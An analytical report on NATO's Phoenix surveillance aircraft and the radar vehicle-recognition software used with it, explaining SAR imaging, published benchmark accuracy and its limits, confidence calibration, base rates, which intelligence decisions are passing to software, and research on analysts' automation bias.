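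The other system, SINBAD (Smart Indicators and Warning Broad Area Detection), is closer to what Terma's software does. It analyses commercial satellite images and alerts users to visible changes, such as new buildings or an unusual concentration of vehicles. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Two Strategic Commands Help Field SINBAD to Assess Commercial Monitoring* (2026) describes it as a pilot to test whether the models and alerts are useful in practice before NATO decides on any longer-term role for them.

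There is no sign that Phoenix data feeds SINBAD, which relies on satellites. Information could more easily flow the other way, because a SINBAD alert about a growing vehicle park would be a good reason to send a Phoenix to look at it, but NATO has not said publicly that this happens. NATO has said that it is still testing how useful SINBAD is, but it has published no comparable evaluation of the recognition software it accepted for the Phoenix years earlier.

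### The position in December 2026

- Installed: Terma's recognition software, at Sigonella since 2019 and handed over to the AGS Support Partnership in 2021. Maven is in full service elsewhere in NATO, and SINBAD is running as a pilot.
- Contracted: Leonardo's integration of the recognition software into the operations centre and the transportable ground stations. It was unfinished when NAGSMA drew up its accounts for 2021, and its present state is not public.
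- Announced: the Triton aircraft, the AGS Expansion programme and the tools that would let NATO users train recognition models themselves.
- Imagined: recognition software for the Phoenix that keeps learning in service without a separate retraining step, or that acts on its own analysis without an analyst. No public document shows that NATO has ordered either.

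## How does software recognise a vehicle in a radar image, and how often is it wrong?

Terma has not published the design of its recognition software or its error rate, but other researchers have tested programs that do the same job. The best of these are right about 99% of the time on the field's best-known test. On a newer, harder test, the best result drops from 96% to 34% when the vehicles are in surroundings that the training images did not include.

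### How the radar makes an image

A synthetic aperture radar sends pulses of radio waves to the side of the aircraft and records the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. The smallest difference in distance the radar can distinguish is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the spread of frequencies in the pulse. A bandwidth of 500 megahertz gives 30 centimetres.

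Two objects side by side at the same distance are harder to separate, because a radar beam widens as it travels. With a wavelength of 3 centimetres and an antenna one metre long, the beam is about 3 kilometres wide at a distance of 100 kilometres. The radar can distinguish finer detail by using the aircraft's movement. As the aircraft flies past, its distance to each point on the ground changes in a slightly different way, and a computer can use those differences to combine the echoes as if one much longer antenna, the "synthetic aperture", had received them. The sideways resolution is roughly λR/2L, where λ is the wavelength, R the distance and L the length of the flight path used. To get a resolution of 30 centimetres at 100 kilometres, the aircraft has to collect echoes along 5 kilometres of its path.

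The result is a map of how strongly each patch of ground reflected the waves. At this resolution, a seven-metre tank hull is only about 23 cells long and doesn't look much like a tank. Metal plates that face the radar or meet at right angles send the waves straight back and appear as bright spots, while a smooth plate at any other angle deflects them and looks dark. The vehicle casts a shadow where it blocks the waves from reaching the ground behind it. Speckle, a graininess caused by echoes reinforcing or cancelling each other within a cell, covers the whole picture.

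The bright spots in the image depend on the angle between the radar and the vehicle. Even a small change in the azimuth (the direction the vehicle faces relative to the radar) or the depression angle (how steeply the radar points down) can change the strongest reflections, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The vehicle's shape can also change. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) mentions turrets that turn, doors that open and fuel tanks that crews can remove.

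A vehicle's surroundings also affect how it appears in a radar image. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows radar images of the same car in several places. Next to a factory, a building's shadow can hide part of the car. Among trees, echoes from the treetops overlap it, because the crown of a tree is closer to the radar than its trunk and so appears shifted towards the aircraft, over whatever is in front of the tree.

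### From a bright spot to a named vehicle

Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, proposed the classic design for recognition software in 1993, and Zhou and colleagues describe its three stages. The first quickly searches the whole image for anything that might be a vehicle. A common method marks each pixel that is much brighter than the ground around it. The cut-off is higher where the background is rougher, which keeps the rate of false alarms about constant. The second stage examines the marked places more closely and discards natural clutter. The third cuts out a small square around each remaining object, often 128 by 128 pixels, and classifies the object.

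Today the classifier is usually a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose settings come from training on labelled images. The early calculations pick up small patterns, such as a bright point beside a dark edge, and later ones combine them into larger patterns. The last step produces a raw number, z, for each class. A standard formula called softmax converts these numbers into confidence scores by dividing e^(z_i) for each class i by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes. If there are only two classes and the raw number for "tank" is 1.8 higher than the one for "bus", the scores are 86% for "tank" and 14% for "bus", the figures the Danish officer gave Andersen and Olsen.

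Softmax scores always add up to 100% across the classes in the training set. If those classes are "tank" and "bus", the software divides 100% between them even when the image shows a combine harvester. It cannot label an object "neither" unless engineers add a separate way to reject unfamiliar objects.

Finally, the program compares the score with a threshold and shows the analyst only the objects that score above it. Errors accumulate from one stage to the next because the classifier examines only what the search has found. If the search finds 95% of the tanks and the classifier recognises 95% of those, the system as a whole recognises about 90%.

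### Why 99% on the best-known test means little

In the 1990s, the US Air Force's research laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA collected airborne radar images of ten types of military vehicle, including the T-72. They released the images as a dataset called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). More than half of the studies in the field still use it, according to Liu and colleagues. In the standard test, a program trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and must then name the vehicles in 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees.

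Two degrees is a small difference, and most of the public images come from the same place. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, checked how much these similarities help a network. A modern network scored 99.1% on the standard test. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, leaving only a frame of grass 16 pixels wide, and trained and tested the network again. It still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground must differ in some way between vehicle types, but nobody outside the original project can check why, because the details of the collection are not public. Other researchers had reported the problem as early as 2004.

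The network did almost as well, at 98.5%, when Shaya blanked out everything except the area around the vehicle. It can therefore score highly using the vehicle alone, but a high score is not evidence that it used the vehicle.

Researchers have also built harder tests from MSTAR. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes one with training images at 17 degrees and test images at up to 45 degrees, but this test covers only three types of vehicle.

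### What happens in a new place or from a new angle

Liu and colleagues, who work at China's National University of Defense Technology, made ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. It contains 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to trucks, in five kinds of surroundings. They trained ten classifiers on it and changed one condition at a time between training and test. These are the best results that any of the ten achieved:

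| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None in particular (a random split of the same images) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Depression angle: trained at 15°, tested at 30° to 60° | 43.1% |
| Surroundings: trained on open ground, tested in city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Azimuth: trained on one sixth of the circle, tested on the rest | 29.0% |

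Telling 40 civilian models apart is much harder than telling a tank from a bus, and guessing would be right only 2.5% of the time. The table therefore does not predict the error rate at Sigonella well. It is better evidence of which changes reduce accuracy most. A new frequency band lowers accuracy by a few percentage points, while a new place or viewing angle cuts it by more than half.

Shaya repeated the test with new surroundings. The network was right 96.8% of the time in the places it had trained on and 22.8% in new ones. When Shaya blanked out the background, accuracy in the new places rose to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network. But this recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost. Most of the loss must have another cause, and the shadows and extra echoes that fall on the vehicle itself are obvious candidates.

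Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network with much more prior training on radar, about 180,000 images of many kinds. It relied on the background even more, correctly naming 79.2% of the MSTAR vehicles from the grass alone, and scored 16.8% in new surroundings. This was one model trained in one way, so a better training method might narrow the gap.

Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied their viewing angles. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

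The Phoenix often views the ground from an angle that neither set of images covers. From a height of 15 kilometres, it sees anything more than about 56 kilometres away at a depression angle below 15 degrees, the shallowest in either set. At 200 kilometres the angle is only about 4 degrees, and shadows are very long. Terma may have trained its software on images from such angles, but if it didn't, good results at steeper angles would be weak evidence of how well the software works on the long-range images that NATO bought the aircraft to collect.

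### Vehicles missing from the training images

An armed force can take radar images of its own vehicles from every side, but not of an opponent's newest tank. Shaya simulated this by training a network on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle and ten types only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified 68.6% of the 30 types but only 9.0% of the other ten, which was worse than the 22.4% it scored when no type had training images at the test angle. It misidentified 89.5% of the images of the ten types as one of the 30, apparently because it had learned to associate the look of the test angle with those 30 types. An analyst who had seen the network do well on familiar vehicles would have little reason to suspect this.

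Shaya describes these as confident misidentifications but reports no confidence scores, so it is unclear how many a confidence threshold would have caught. A threshold catches unfamiliar objects only if they score low. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that some unknown images, including ones designed to deceive, receive high scores.

Some methods are designed to reject unfamiliar targets. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) tests one on radar signals under jamming, which is transmission intended to confuse the radar. The program named 96.3% of the familiar targets correctly. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar target chosen at random, it had a 90.5% chance of ranking the familiar one as more familiar. This is encouraging, but the test used only three classes of familiar target and one-dimensional range profiles, which show only how the echo varies with distance.

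Shaya proposes a simpler safeguard. The system always has the angle from which it took an image, so it can calculate how far that angle is from the one in the nearest training image of each candidate type. If the gap is large, it can leave the decision to an analyst.

Engineers can also fill gaps with simulated images. According to NATO's Science and Technology Organization (NATO STO, 2022), an alliance research group on target recognition concluded that nobody can collect enough real images, because a target's appearance varies too much with angle and moving parts. Camus and colleagues, whose work the French defence ministry funds, trained a network only on simulated images made from 3D models of vehicles found on the internet. The network was right 87.9% of the time on the real MSTAR images.

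That is lower than 99% but in one way more convincing, because the simulated backgrounds varied at random and this network could not learn which patch of grass went with which vehicle. Its mistakes also make sense. It recognised 76.1% of the T-72s and mistook 20.4% for T-62s, an older Soviet tank of similar size. If "main battle tank" counts as a correct answer for both, overall accuracy rises to 92.1%. Software may therefore deserve more trust when it reports a tank than when it reports a T-72. However, the simulated viewing angles were within three degrees of the real ones, so the test left out the large changes of angle that cause the most trouble.

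### Decoys and deliberate deception

Neither MSTAR's ten vehicle types nor the 40 in ATRNet-STAR include a decoy, so the accuracy figures do not cover decoys. Errors are likely, because a dummy tank with metal reflectors in the right places produces much the same bright spots as a real one, and the network has learned to label those spots "tank". It may therefore mislabel a decoy even when it is working as trained.

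Zhou and colleagues also list adversarial changes among the unsolved problems. These are small, computer-calculated alterations that push a network towards a wrong answer. A researcher in a laboratory can edit the image's pixels, but an enemy without access to NATO's computers would have to change the radar echoes, for instance by fixing reflectors to a vehicle in a pattern that still works as the aircraft moves. This is harder, but the enemy can choose the place and has time to prepare. An error rate measured on vehicles that nobody was trying to hide or imitate is probably lower than the rate would be in a war.

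### What "over 90 percent" leaves out

SATIM and ICEYE sell software that finds ships, aircraft and vehicles in satellite radar images, and they advertise its accuracy as "exceeding 90 percent", according to *AI powered SAR imagery analysis tool launched by SATIM and ICEYE* (Schreiber, 2025). The report does not include the number or source of the test images, or the number of false alarms. It is also unclear whether the figure is the share of objects that the software found or the share that it named correctly.

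An average over several kinds of object can also hide poor accuracy on one of them. Suppose a test contains 900 ships and 100 vehicles, and the software gets 95% of the ships right but only half of the vehicles. It is right 905 times out of 1,000, so the seller can truthfully advertise more than 90% accuracy, but a buyer who wants to find tanks can't tell from that figure that the software gets half of the vehicles wrong.

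Other announcements contain no figure. Lockheed Martin flew a radar with automatic ship recognition off the American west coast in 2025. The company's statement, in ASDNews' *LM Revolutionizes Maritime Surveillance with AI-Powered Technology*, calls the test successful but gives no error rate.

### Thirty-seven tanks at 86 percent

An analyst can use a confidence score to judge how far to trust an answer, but only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, gives the example of 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.9. If the model is calibrated, 90 of them are correct.

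If each of the officer's 37 tanks had a calibrated score of 86%, about five of them (37 × 0.14 = 5.2) would probably be something else. An honest summary would be "about 32 tanks among these 37 objects". If the errors are also independent, meaning that a mistake about one object doesn't change the chance of a mistake about another, the chance that all 37 are tanks is 0.86^37, or about 0.4%.

Errors probably come in groups. If a row of identical buses is parked at the same angle, the software may well get all of them right or all of them wrong. In the extreme case where all 37 answers are right or wrong together, there is an 86% chance of 37 real tanks and a 14% chance of none. The average number of errors is still about five, but about one such report in seven would describe a tank force that does not exist. An analyst cannot tell from a list of separate scores which of these situations applies.

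These figures assume that answers scored at 86% confidence are right 86% of the time. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, tested how well networks' confidence matched their accuracy on MSTAR images. They grouped each network's answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. One network was right 97.9% of the time, with an average gap of one percentage point. Another was right 76.4% of the time and badly overconfident, with a gap of 18 points. The second network had been almost perfect on its validation images, which developers hold back from training to check their work, so they would have had no warning. If a score of 86% were 18 points too high, only about 68% of those answers would be right, and 12 of the 37 tank identifications would be wrong.

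Engineers can adjust the scores after training. In a common method, temperature scaling, they divide all the raw numbers by one constant, chosen to make the scores fit the validation images. For Lee and Kim's well-calibrated network, this doubled the gap between confidence and accuracy to two points. The network had made no mistakes on the validation images, so the adjustment raised its confidence even further. To correct overconfidence, engineers need validation images hard enough that the network gets some wrong.

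### Forty tanks among ten thousand objects

Even software with low error rates can be wrong most of the time when it reports a tank, because tanks are rare. Suppose a Phoenix surveys an area with 10,000 vehicle-sized objects, 40 of which are tanks, and the software flags 90% of the tanks and 1% of everything else. It correctly flags 36 tanks, but it also flags about 100 of the other 9,960 objects, so only roughly one in four flags is right.

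The overall accuracy in this example is 99%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.6%, because it would classify 9,960 of the 10,000 objects correctly. Anyone judging how useful the software is needs to know the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and how common tanks are in the area. If half of the 10,000 objects were tanks, as might be the case at an army depot, the same software would flag 4,500 real tanks and 50 other objects, and 99% of its flags would be correct.

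Confidence scores have the same weakness. Suppose engineers calibrated the software on a collection in which half the objects were tanks, so the starting odds were even. A score of 86% then means the image has raised the odds of a tank to about 6 to 1. In the area with 40 tanks among 10,000 objects, the starting odds are 1 to 249. If the image is equally strong evidence there, the new odds are about 6 to 249, and the chance of a tank is 2.4%. The software would still display 86% unless somebody had corrected it for the area.

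Moving the threshold changes the mix of errors. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the other two use invented but plausible rates:

| Threshold | Tanks found | Tanks missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (finds 98%, 5% false alarms) | 39 | 1 | 498 | 7% |
| Medium (finds 90%, 1% false alarms) | 36 | 4 | 100 | 26% |
| High (finds 70%, 0.1% false alarms) | 28 | 12 | 10 | 74% |

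If checking a flag takes an analyst two minutes, the low threshold creates about 18 hours of work and the high one a little over an hour. The high threshold looks more accurate to the analyst because most of the flags are correct, but it misses 12 tanks. NASA's classifiers for pictures from Mars also hide results below a threshold, and *Mars Image Content Classification* (2021) calls good calibration vital for that reason. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many missed tanks to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. Only better software or more information can reduce both kinds of error at once.

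A second source can remove most of the false flags. Suppose analysts compare each of the 136 flags with a satellite photograph, and this check also recognises 90% of tanks and wrongly accepts 1% of other objects. About 32 real tanks and one false flag would remain. This works only if errors in the two sources are independent. A good decoy might look like a tank in both, and an analyst who already knows the software's answer may not judge the photograph independently.

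### What checking the first 300 detections proves

The officer told Andersen and Olsen that operators would validate the first 300 targets the software identified. The officer was describing ships at that point, but the same procedure could apply to vehicles. If analysts checked 300 detections and found 258 correct, or 86%, the usual margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 / 300), or about 4 percentage points, so the true figure would probably lie between 82% and 90%.

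That calculation assumes the 300 detections are a random sample of the software's future work, but the first 300 are unlikely to be. They might come from a few flights over one region in one season, and many may be repeated images of the same vehicles. If they show only 30 different vehicles, and the software is consistently right or wrong about each, the effective sample size is 30 and the margin grows to about 12 points. If the flights were over open ground in summer, the result applies only to those conditions. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a program that had passed such a check could have lost most of its accuracy in a forest.

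Checking detections also leaves out the tanks the software missed. To estimate how many it misses, somebody has to search a sample of the images without its help, or place vehicles in known positions and count how many it finds. The checkers also need better evidence than the radar image the software used. If they only look at the same image again, they are measuring how often people agree with the software, and both could mistake the same bus for a tank.

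When targets are rare, a test on 300 objects is small even under ideal conditions. Suppose analysts pick 300 random objects that are not tanks, and the software flags none of them. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, because software with that rate has about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 300. In the area with 10,000 objects, a 1% rate produced 100 false tank detections.

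## Which decisions would pass from people to software?

In the American and NATO programmes that officials have described in public, the work that has passed to software is mostly searching and sorting, while people still decide what the findings mean. The clearest exception is the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps for the American government and armed forces. By June 2025 it was sending out some reports that no person had worked on. NATO has published little about how analysts at Sigonella use Terma's software, so NGA is the best public guide to where such software could lead, even though it works mainly with satellite images.

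### Nine tasks on a Phoenix mission

| Task | Who decides now | What software could produce | What a person would still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to point the radar | NATO headquarters and the force's tasking staff; the crew in flight | A ranked list of places to look | Set priorities between members |
| Finding objects | Analyst | Marks on the image | Check the marks and search some unmarked ground |
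| Naming objects | Analyst | A class or type with a confidence score | Accept, change or reject the name |
| Spotting change | Analyst | A map of differences between two images | Decide which differences matter |
| Ranking what analysts see first | Analysts, who forward urgent findings at once | An ordered queue | Override the order |
| Fusing sources | Fusion Branch analysts | One combined entry for each object | Judge whether the sources are independent |
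| Drafting the report | Analysts | A draft or a finished report | Edit and approve it, or nothing |
| Re-routing the aircraft | Pilot, or the stored decision tree if the link fails | A new route or a place to circle | Approve the route |
| Proposing a course of action | The commander's staff | A list of options | Choose, or look for other options |

Terma's system covers two of these tasks, finding objects and naming them.

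Collection managers, the intelligence staff who match commanders' questions to the available sensors, make many of the decisions about where to look. *The Heart of Decision Superiority* (Bellione, 2023) warns that the volume of data can overwhelm them and urges them to use machine learning. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has so far described a simpler tool. In a speech published as *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025), the agency's director at the time said the tool cut the time needed to request satellite images from 60 minutes to five during exercises in 2024. People still decided which images to request.

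A program that chose where to send the aircraft would have to weigh Denmark's interest in the Arctic against other members' interest in Crimea, and somebody would have to set those weights. Its choices could also be self-confirming. If it sent the aircraft wherever it had found tanks before, it would collect little evidence about anywhere else.

NGA has gone further in using software to find objects. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, its associate director for operations, said in June 2026 that computer vision (software that recognises things in images) runs on each image before an analyst studies it and helps to show which images are worth opening, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. Whitworth put the output at millions of detections a day. Checking just two million at ten seconds each would take about 5,600 hours, or a full day's work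 for 700 analysts. Bredenkamp (2026), in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, told Congress that the data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. If detections grew at the same rate, checking them all would require more than 2,000 analysts.

Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, described a similar division of work in May 2026. He said AI was shortening the time from collection to usable product in imagery analysis, change detection and the fusion of sources, so analysts could concentrate on tasks that need human judgement instead of "pattern recognition at scale" (Breaking Defense, *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*, 2026).

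Detecting a change is hard to separate in practice from judging whether it matters. To detect change, software compares two images of the same place. A field may look different because tanks have crossed it, because it has rained, or because the aircraft flew a different path and the radar echoes returned at another angle. Using software to filter out the unimportant differences automates part of the judgement that Lynch wants to leave to analysts.

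Fusion is also difficult when reports contradict each other. Lynch gave the example of two conflicting reports reaching a multinational headquarters from national AI models trained on different images, and asked which one the commander should use and on what basis (Zoldi, 2026, *NATO's GEOINT Imperative*). Fusion software could make this worse by hiding the conflict. If one model gives a 90% chance of a tank and the other 20%, the average of 55% looks like ordinary uncertainty, although at least one model may be badly wrong. Lynch wants NATO and its commercial partners to use one common model. That would prevent such contradictions, but every ally would then share that model's mistakes, with no second model to reveal them.

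If software proposed new routes, its detections would influence where the aircraft collects data next. Suppose the software reports a convoy and proposes that the Phoenix circle over it. The pilot can check that the new route is safe and that the aircraft has clearance to fly it, but may have no way to tell whether the convoy is real. If it isn't, NATO loses the data the aircraft would have collected on its original route.

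### "This is a tank" and "avoid this bridge"

People can in principle check whether software is right about facts, such as which vehicles are near a bridge. Advice about whether to cross the bridge also depends on forecasts and on how much people care about different outcomes, so software could identify every vehicle correctly and still give bad advice.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the enemy has mined a bridge, and the only alternative is a long detour. Let L be the harm if a mine explodes under the column and C the harm caused by the delay. The expected harm of crossing is 0.1 × L, so by this simple calculation the commander should take the detour only if L is more than ten times C. A program that recommends avoiding the bridge at 10% has that ratio built into it. Either somebody chose the ratio or the program learned it from past decisions, and neither the radar image nor a better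 recognition model can show whether it is right. For example, the delay might leave another unit surrounded, which would make C very large.

Advice is also harder to test, because if the commander takes the detour, nobody learns what would have happened on the bridge. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) makes this point about AI that advises governments on whether to go to war. When an enemy breaks a code, evidence of the failure eventually appears, but nobody can rerun history to see whether a different decision about war would have turned out better.

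They also sort the tasks that AI could do by whose work it would replace. Detecting vehicles in an image is low-level work for junior staff, finding patterns in enemy movements is for trained analysts, and proposing courses of action is for senior analysts. The levels describe seniority, not stakes, since a false tank detection at the lowest level can distort the patterns found and then the courses of action proposed.

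Some outputs both describe an object and recommend an action. The label "tank" only describes the object, but "high-priority target" also recommends what to do about it. A ranked queue recommends an action too, because its order is a suggestion about what analysts should examine first.

NATO is testing software that suggests actions. At NATO FUSE, a two-day experiment in Latvia, more than 30 countries and 100 companies tried out systems for countering drones, sharing data and targeting. IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting* reports that the AI may sift sensor data and suggest options, while people keep the decision to engage. One aim is to cut the time between information and decision by more than half. A commander can still refuse every option, but is less likely to think of one the software left out when there is less time to decide.

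### Reports that no person has touched

NGA labels its AI-generated products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the label, which Whitworth described in June 2025, shows whether software interpreted the image, sent out the result, or both. Software also fills in the label. Whitworth wanted readers, who include combat commanders, the defence secretary and the president, to know how a product was made so that they could weigh the risk and ask questions.

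Labelling the product is more open than sending it out without a label, but the reader, rather than an analyst, must now decide whether the finding needs another look. A president can ask NGA to check, but probably won't unless something seems odd, and a bus misidentified as a tank doesn't seem odd in a written report.

Someone also has to decide in advance which kinds of report may go out without an analyst reading them. That decision replaces an analyst's decision about each report, so a mistake in it affects every report of that kind. Whitworth said a person may still need to double-check the software in targeting, warning and safe navigation. Much of the Phoenix's work is warning, and analysts at Sigonella also support targeting. By Whitworth's standard, a person should still check much of what leaves the base.

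Speed will make this harder. The American recognition program, NGA Maven, had 20,000 active users in May 2025, more than four times as many as in March 2024. It is separate from the Maven Smart System that NATO bought, though both grew out of the same Pentagon project. Whitworth said a 20-person team at Fort Bragg had used the two together to match or exceed the efficiency of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 people. He did not compare the two teams' error rates.

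US Army leaders want units to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time to look at an image and a label, but not to order a second image from another sensor.

Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, who took over NGA in November 2025, promises that humans will stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). Someone must still decide which decisions those are, often before anyone knows how a commander will use the result.

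### Decisions that did not exist before

An organisation that uses recognition software has to choose a training set and a threshold, which an analyst working without it does not. According to Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026), Lynch said in May 2026 that besides who may share what, allies have to ask whose model to use, on what training data, with what documented assumptions and confidence threshold, and in what context.

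Müller and colleagues distinguish the users of software from the developers, who build it, and the integrators, who fit it into an organisation's existing work. They argue that most discussions overlook the integrators. In their example, the Japanese navy in the Second World War reused codewords, which helped the Americans discover the plan to attack Midway. The weakness was in how people used the code, and better training might have prevented it. For the Phoenix, Terma is the developer and the analysts are the main users. Leonardo had the contract for the technical integration, but connecting the software to other computers does not determine how analysts should work with it.

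The first new decision is which images to train on. Terma has the expertise to choose them, but the force knows where its aircraft will fly and from what angles they will capture images. It would be sensible for Terma to propose the training set and for somebody at Sigonella to approve it. Analysts also help make this decision once their answers become training data. According to Baker, NGA already feeds its analysts' observations back into its AI systems. If a busy analyst accepts a wrong label, the next version can be trained on that mistake. Bellione also warns that an enemy could tamper with the data.

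Somebody must then decide which classes the software uses. If "ambulance" is not among them, an analyst who reads "truck" may never learn that the vehicle was an ambulance. A single class for "military vehicle" is harder to define, since a pickup may carry vegetables or a machine gun. The intelligence staff who know what commanders need to tell apart should choose the classes, with advice from lawyers on vehicles that the laws of war protect. If they leave the choice to the developer, the classes will probably depend on which labelled images are available.

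A developer can calculate how many missed tanks and false alarms to expect at each threshold, but not how many missed tanks are acceptable to save an hour of an analyst's time. The commander who needs the intelligence should choose the threshold, and may want a different one for each mission. A commander may accept hundreds of false alarms when watching for the first sign of an invasion, but should not when compiling a list of targets.

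Someone must also decide whether the software deletes objects below the threshold, shows them faintly or puts them in a second list. If it deletes them, nobody can later sample them to find out what it missed. An interface designer may make this choice without noticing that it is an intelligence decision, so the officer in charge of the analysts should make it explicitly.

Retraining a recognition model used to take months, so people rarely had to decide when to do it. An NGA field tool now lets troops train a new one in hours or days. That helps when a new vehicle appears, but it leaves little time for testing. In August 2024 NGA announced a pilot scheme to accredit models, and by May 2025 it had accredited two. Bellione doubts that the military's existing test methods suit systems that learn. Whoever retrains a model has an interest in seeing it used, so someone else should approve the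 new version.

Finally, somebody needs the authority to switch the software off. The force's commander already holds the "red card" for an aircraft that is unfit to fly, and could hold one for the software too. The force would have to choose a warning sign in advance, such as a certain error rate in a weekly sample, and keep enough analysts to carry on without the software. If NATO had bought more aircraft on the assumption that software would do most of the searching, the commander would be reluctant to switch it off because many images would go unexamined.

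### Four kinds of influence

Software can shape a decision even when a person formally makes it. Andersen and Olsen describe this with four categories that come from design research. Tromp, Hekkert and Verbeek (2011), in *Design for Socially Responsible Behavior*, sort the influence of products by force, which can be weak or strong, and by salience, meaning how apparent the influence is to the user:

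| Influence | Force | Visibility | Example from the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Strong | Apparent | A speed camera |
| Persuasive | Weak | Apparent | A campaign for healthy eating |
| Seductive | Weak | Hidden | A microwave oven, which leads families to eat together less often |
| Decisive | Strong | Hidden | A building without lifts, which makes people use the stairs |

The category depends on how a person experiences the product, so nobody can assign it from the design alone. Some drivers experience a speed camera as persuasive and others as coercive. The same driver may see a reserved parking space as a polite request on a quiet day and as a prohibition when running late. Tromp and colleagues wrote about designs that serve social goals such as road safety, so applying their categories to intelligence work extends them beyond their original use.

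A highlighted area on a radar image is persuasive by the original definition, because the analyst can see the highlight and knows that software put it there. Andersen and Olsen class it as seductive because it steers the analyst only gently. An analyst drawn to three marked areas may also look less carefully at the unmarked ground without noticing, and that effect is seductive because it is hidden.

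They also call it coercive when a commander keeps troops off a road because drone data show that nobody uses it. This seems too strong, because the data give the commander a reason to avoid the road but leave the choice open, as persuasion does. It would be coercive if, for example, the planning software blocked every route along that road.

When software ranks images for analysts to review, its influence depends on their workload. If a flight produces 400 images and the analysts have time to examine them all, the ranking affects only which ones they see first. If they have time for only 100, it determines which 300 nobody looks at. Analysts who know how the software ranks the images can notice this and ask for more time or a different order. If they assume that the images appear in order of arrival, the influence is hidden from them, and it grows from weak to decisive as the work piles up,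 even though the software has not changed.

A finished report written by software can be decisive from the start. The reader sees the conclusion but not the objects that fell below the threshold, the classes the software lacked or the alternative identifications it rejected. NGA labels such reports as written by software, but the label does not reduce the software's influence, because the reader still has nothing else to go on. To reduce it, NGA would have to give the reader the image and the rejected alternatives, or have an analyst examine the image before seeing the software's answer.

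## Would analysts catch the software's mistakes?

Analysts would probably reject most of the objects that the software wrongly marks as tanks, but they would accept a good number. Tanks that the software fails to mark would be harder to catch. Users of recognition software are usually assured that a person validates every output, and the Danish officer described the plan for the Phoenix that way. Nobody has published a test of how well the analysts at Sigonella catch the software's mistakes. In the closest experiment, trained American operators searching sonar images accepted about a quarter of the software's false alarms.

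### Wrong flags, missing flags and good advice ignored

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for over-reliance on a machine. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output. For example, the software marks a bus as a tank, and the analyst reports a tank. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, the software leaves a tank unmarked, and the analyst never looks at that part of the image. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which a person rejects good advice from a machine. An analyst who has seen too many false alarms might delete a correct "tank" label.

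People have died both when operators trusted automated systems too much and when they trusted them too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile's automated identification system contributed to three deaths. The organisation operating the missiles had made the automated settings its default. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected the identification.

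### Trained operators with sonar images

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 active-duty military personnel formally trained to find threats on the sea floor. The operators scrolled through real sonar recordings to which the experimenters had added artificial targets. Each recording contained five objects of the most important type, among rocks, wrecks and fish traps. In some sessions, software drew a dashed circle around anything it classed as that type, and the operator had to accept or reject each circle. The software's error rates are secret, but the experimenters designed it to perform like systems already in service.

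The operators found 79.4% of the main targets with the software and 78.7% without it. In their first session with the software's circles, they accepted 27% of the false ones and rejected 22% of the correct ones. The software did not save them time either, as they averaged 103 minutes with it and 89 without it, though the evidence for a real difference is weak.

Operators had about the same false-alarm rate without the software, so the false circles may not have misled them. They may have accepted those circles because the circled objects looked like targets to them too. But a commander still cannot rely on an analyst to correct a mistake that the analyst would have made unaided.

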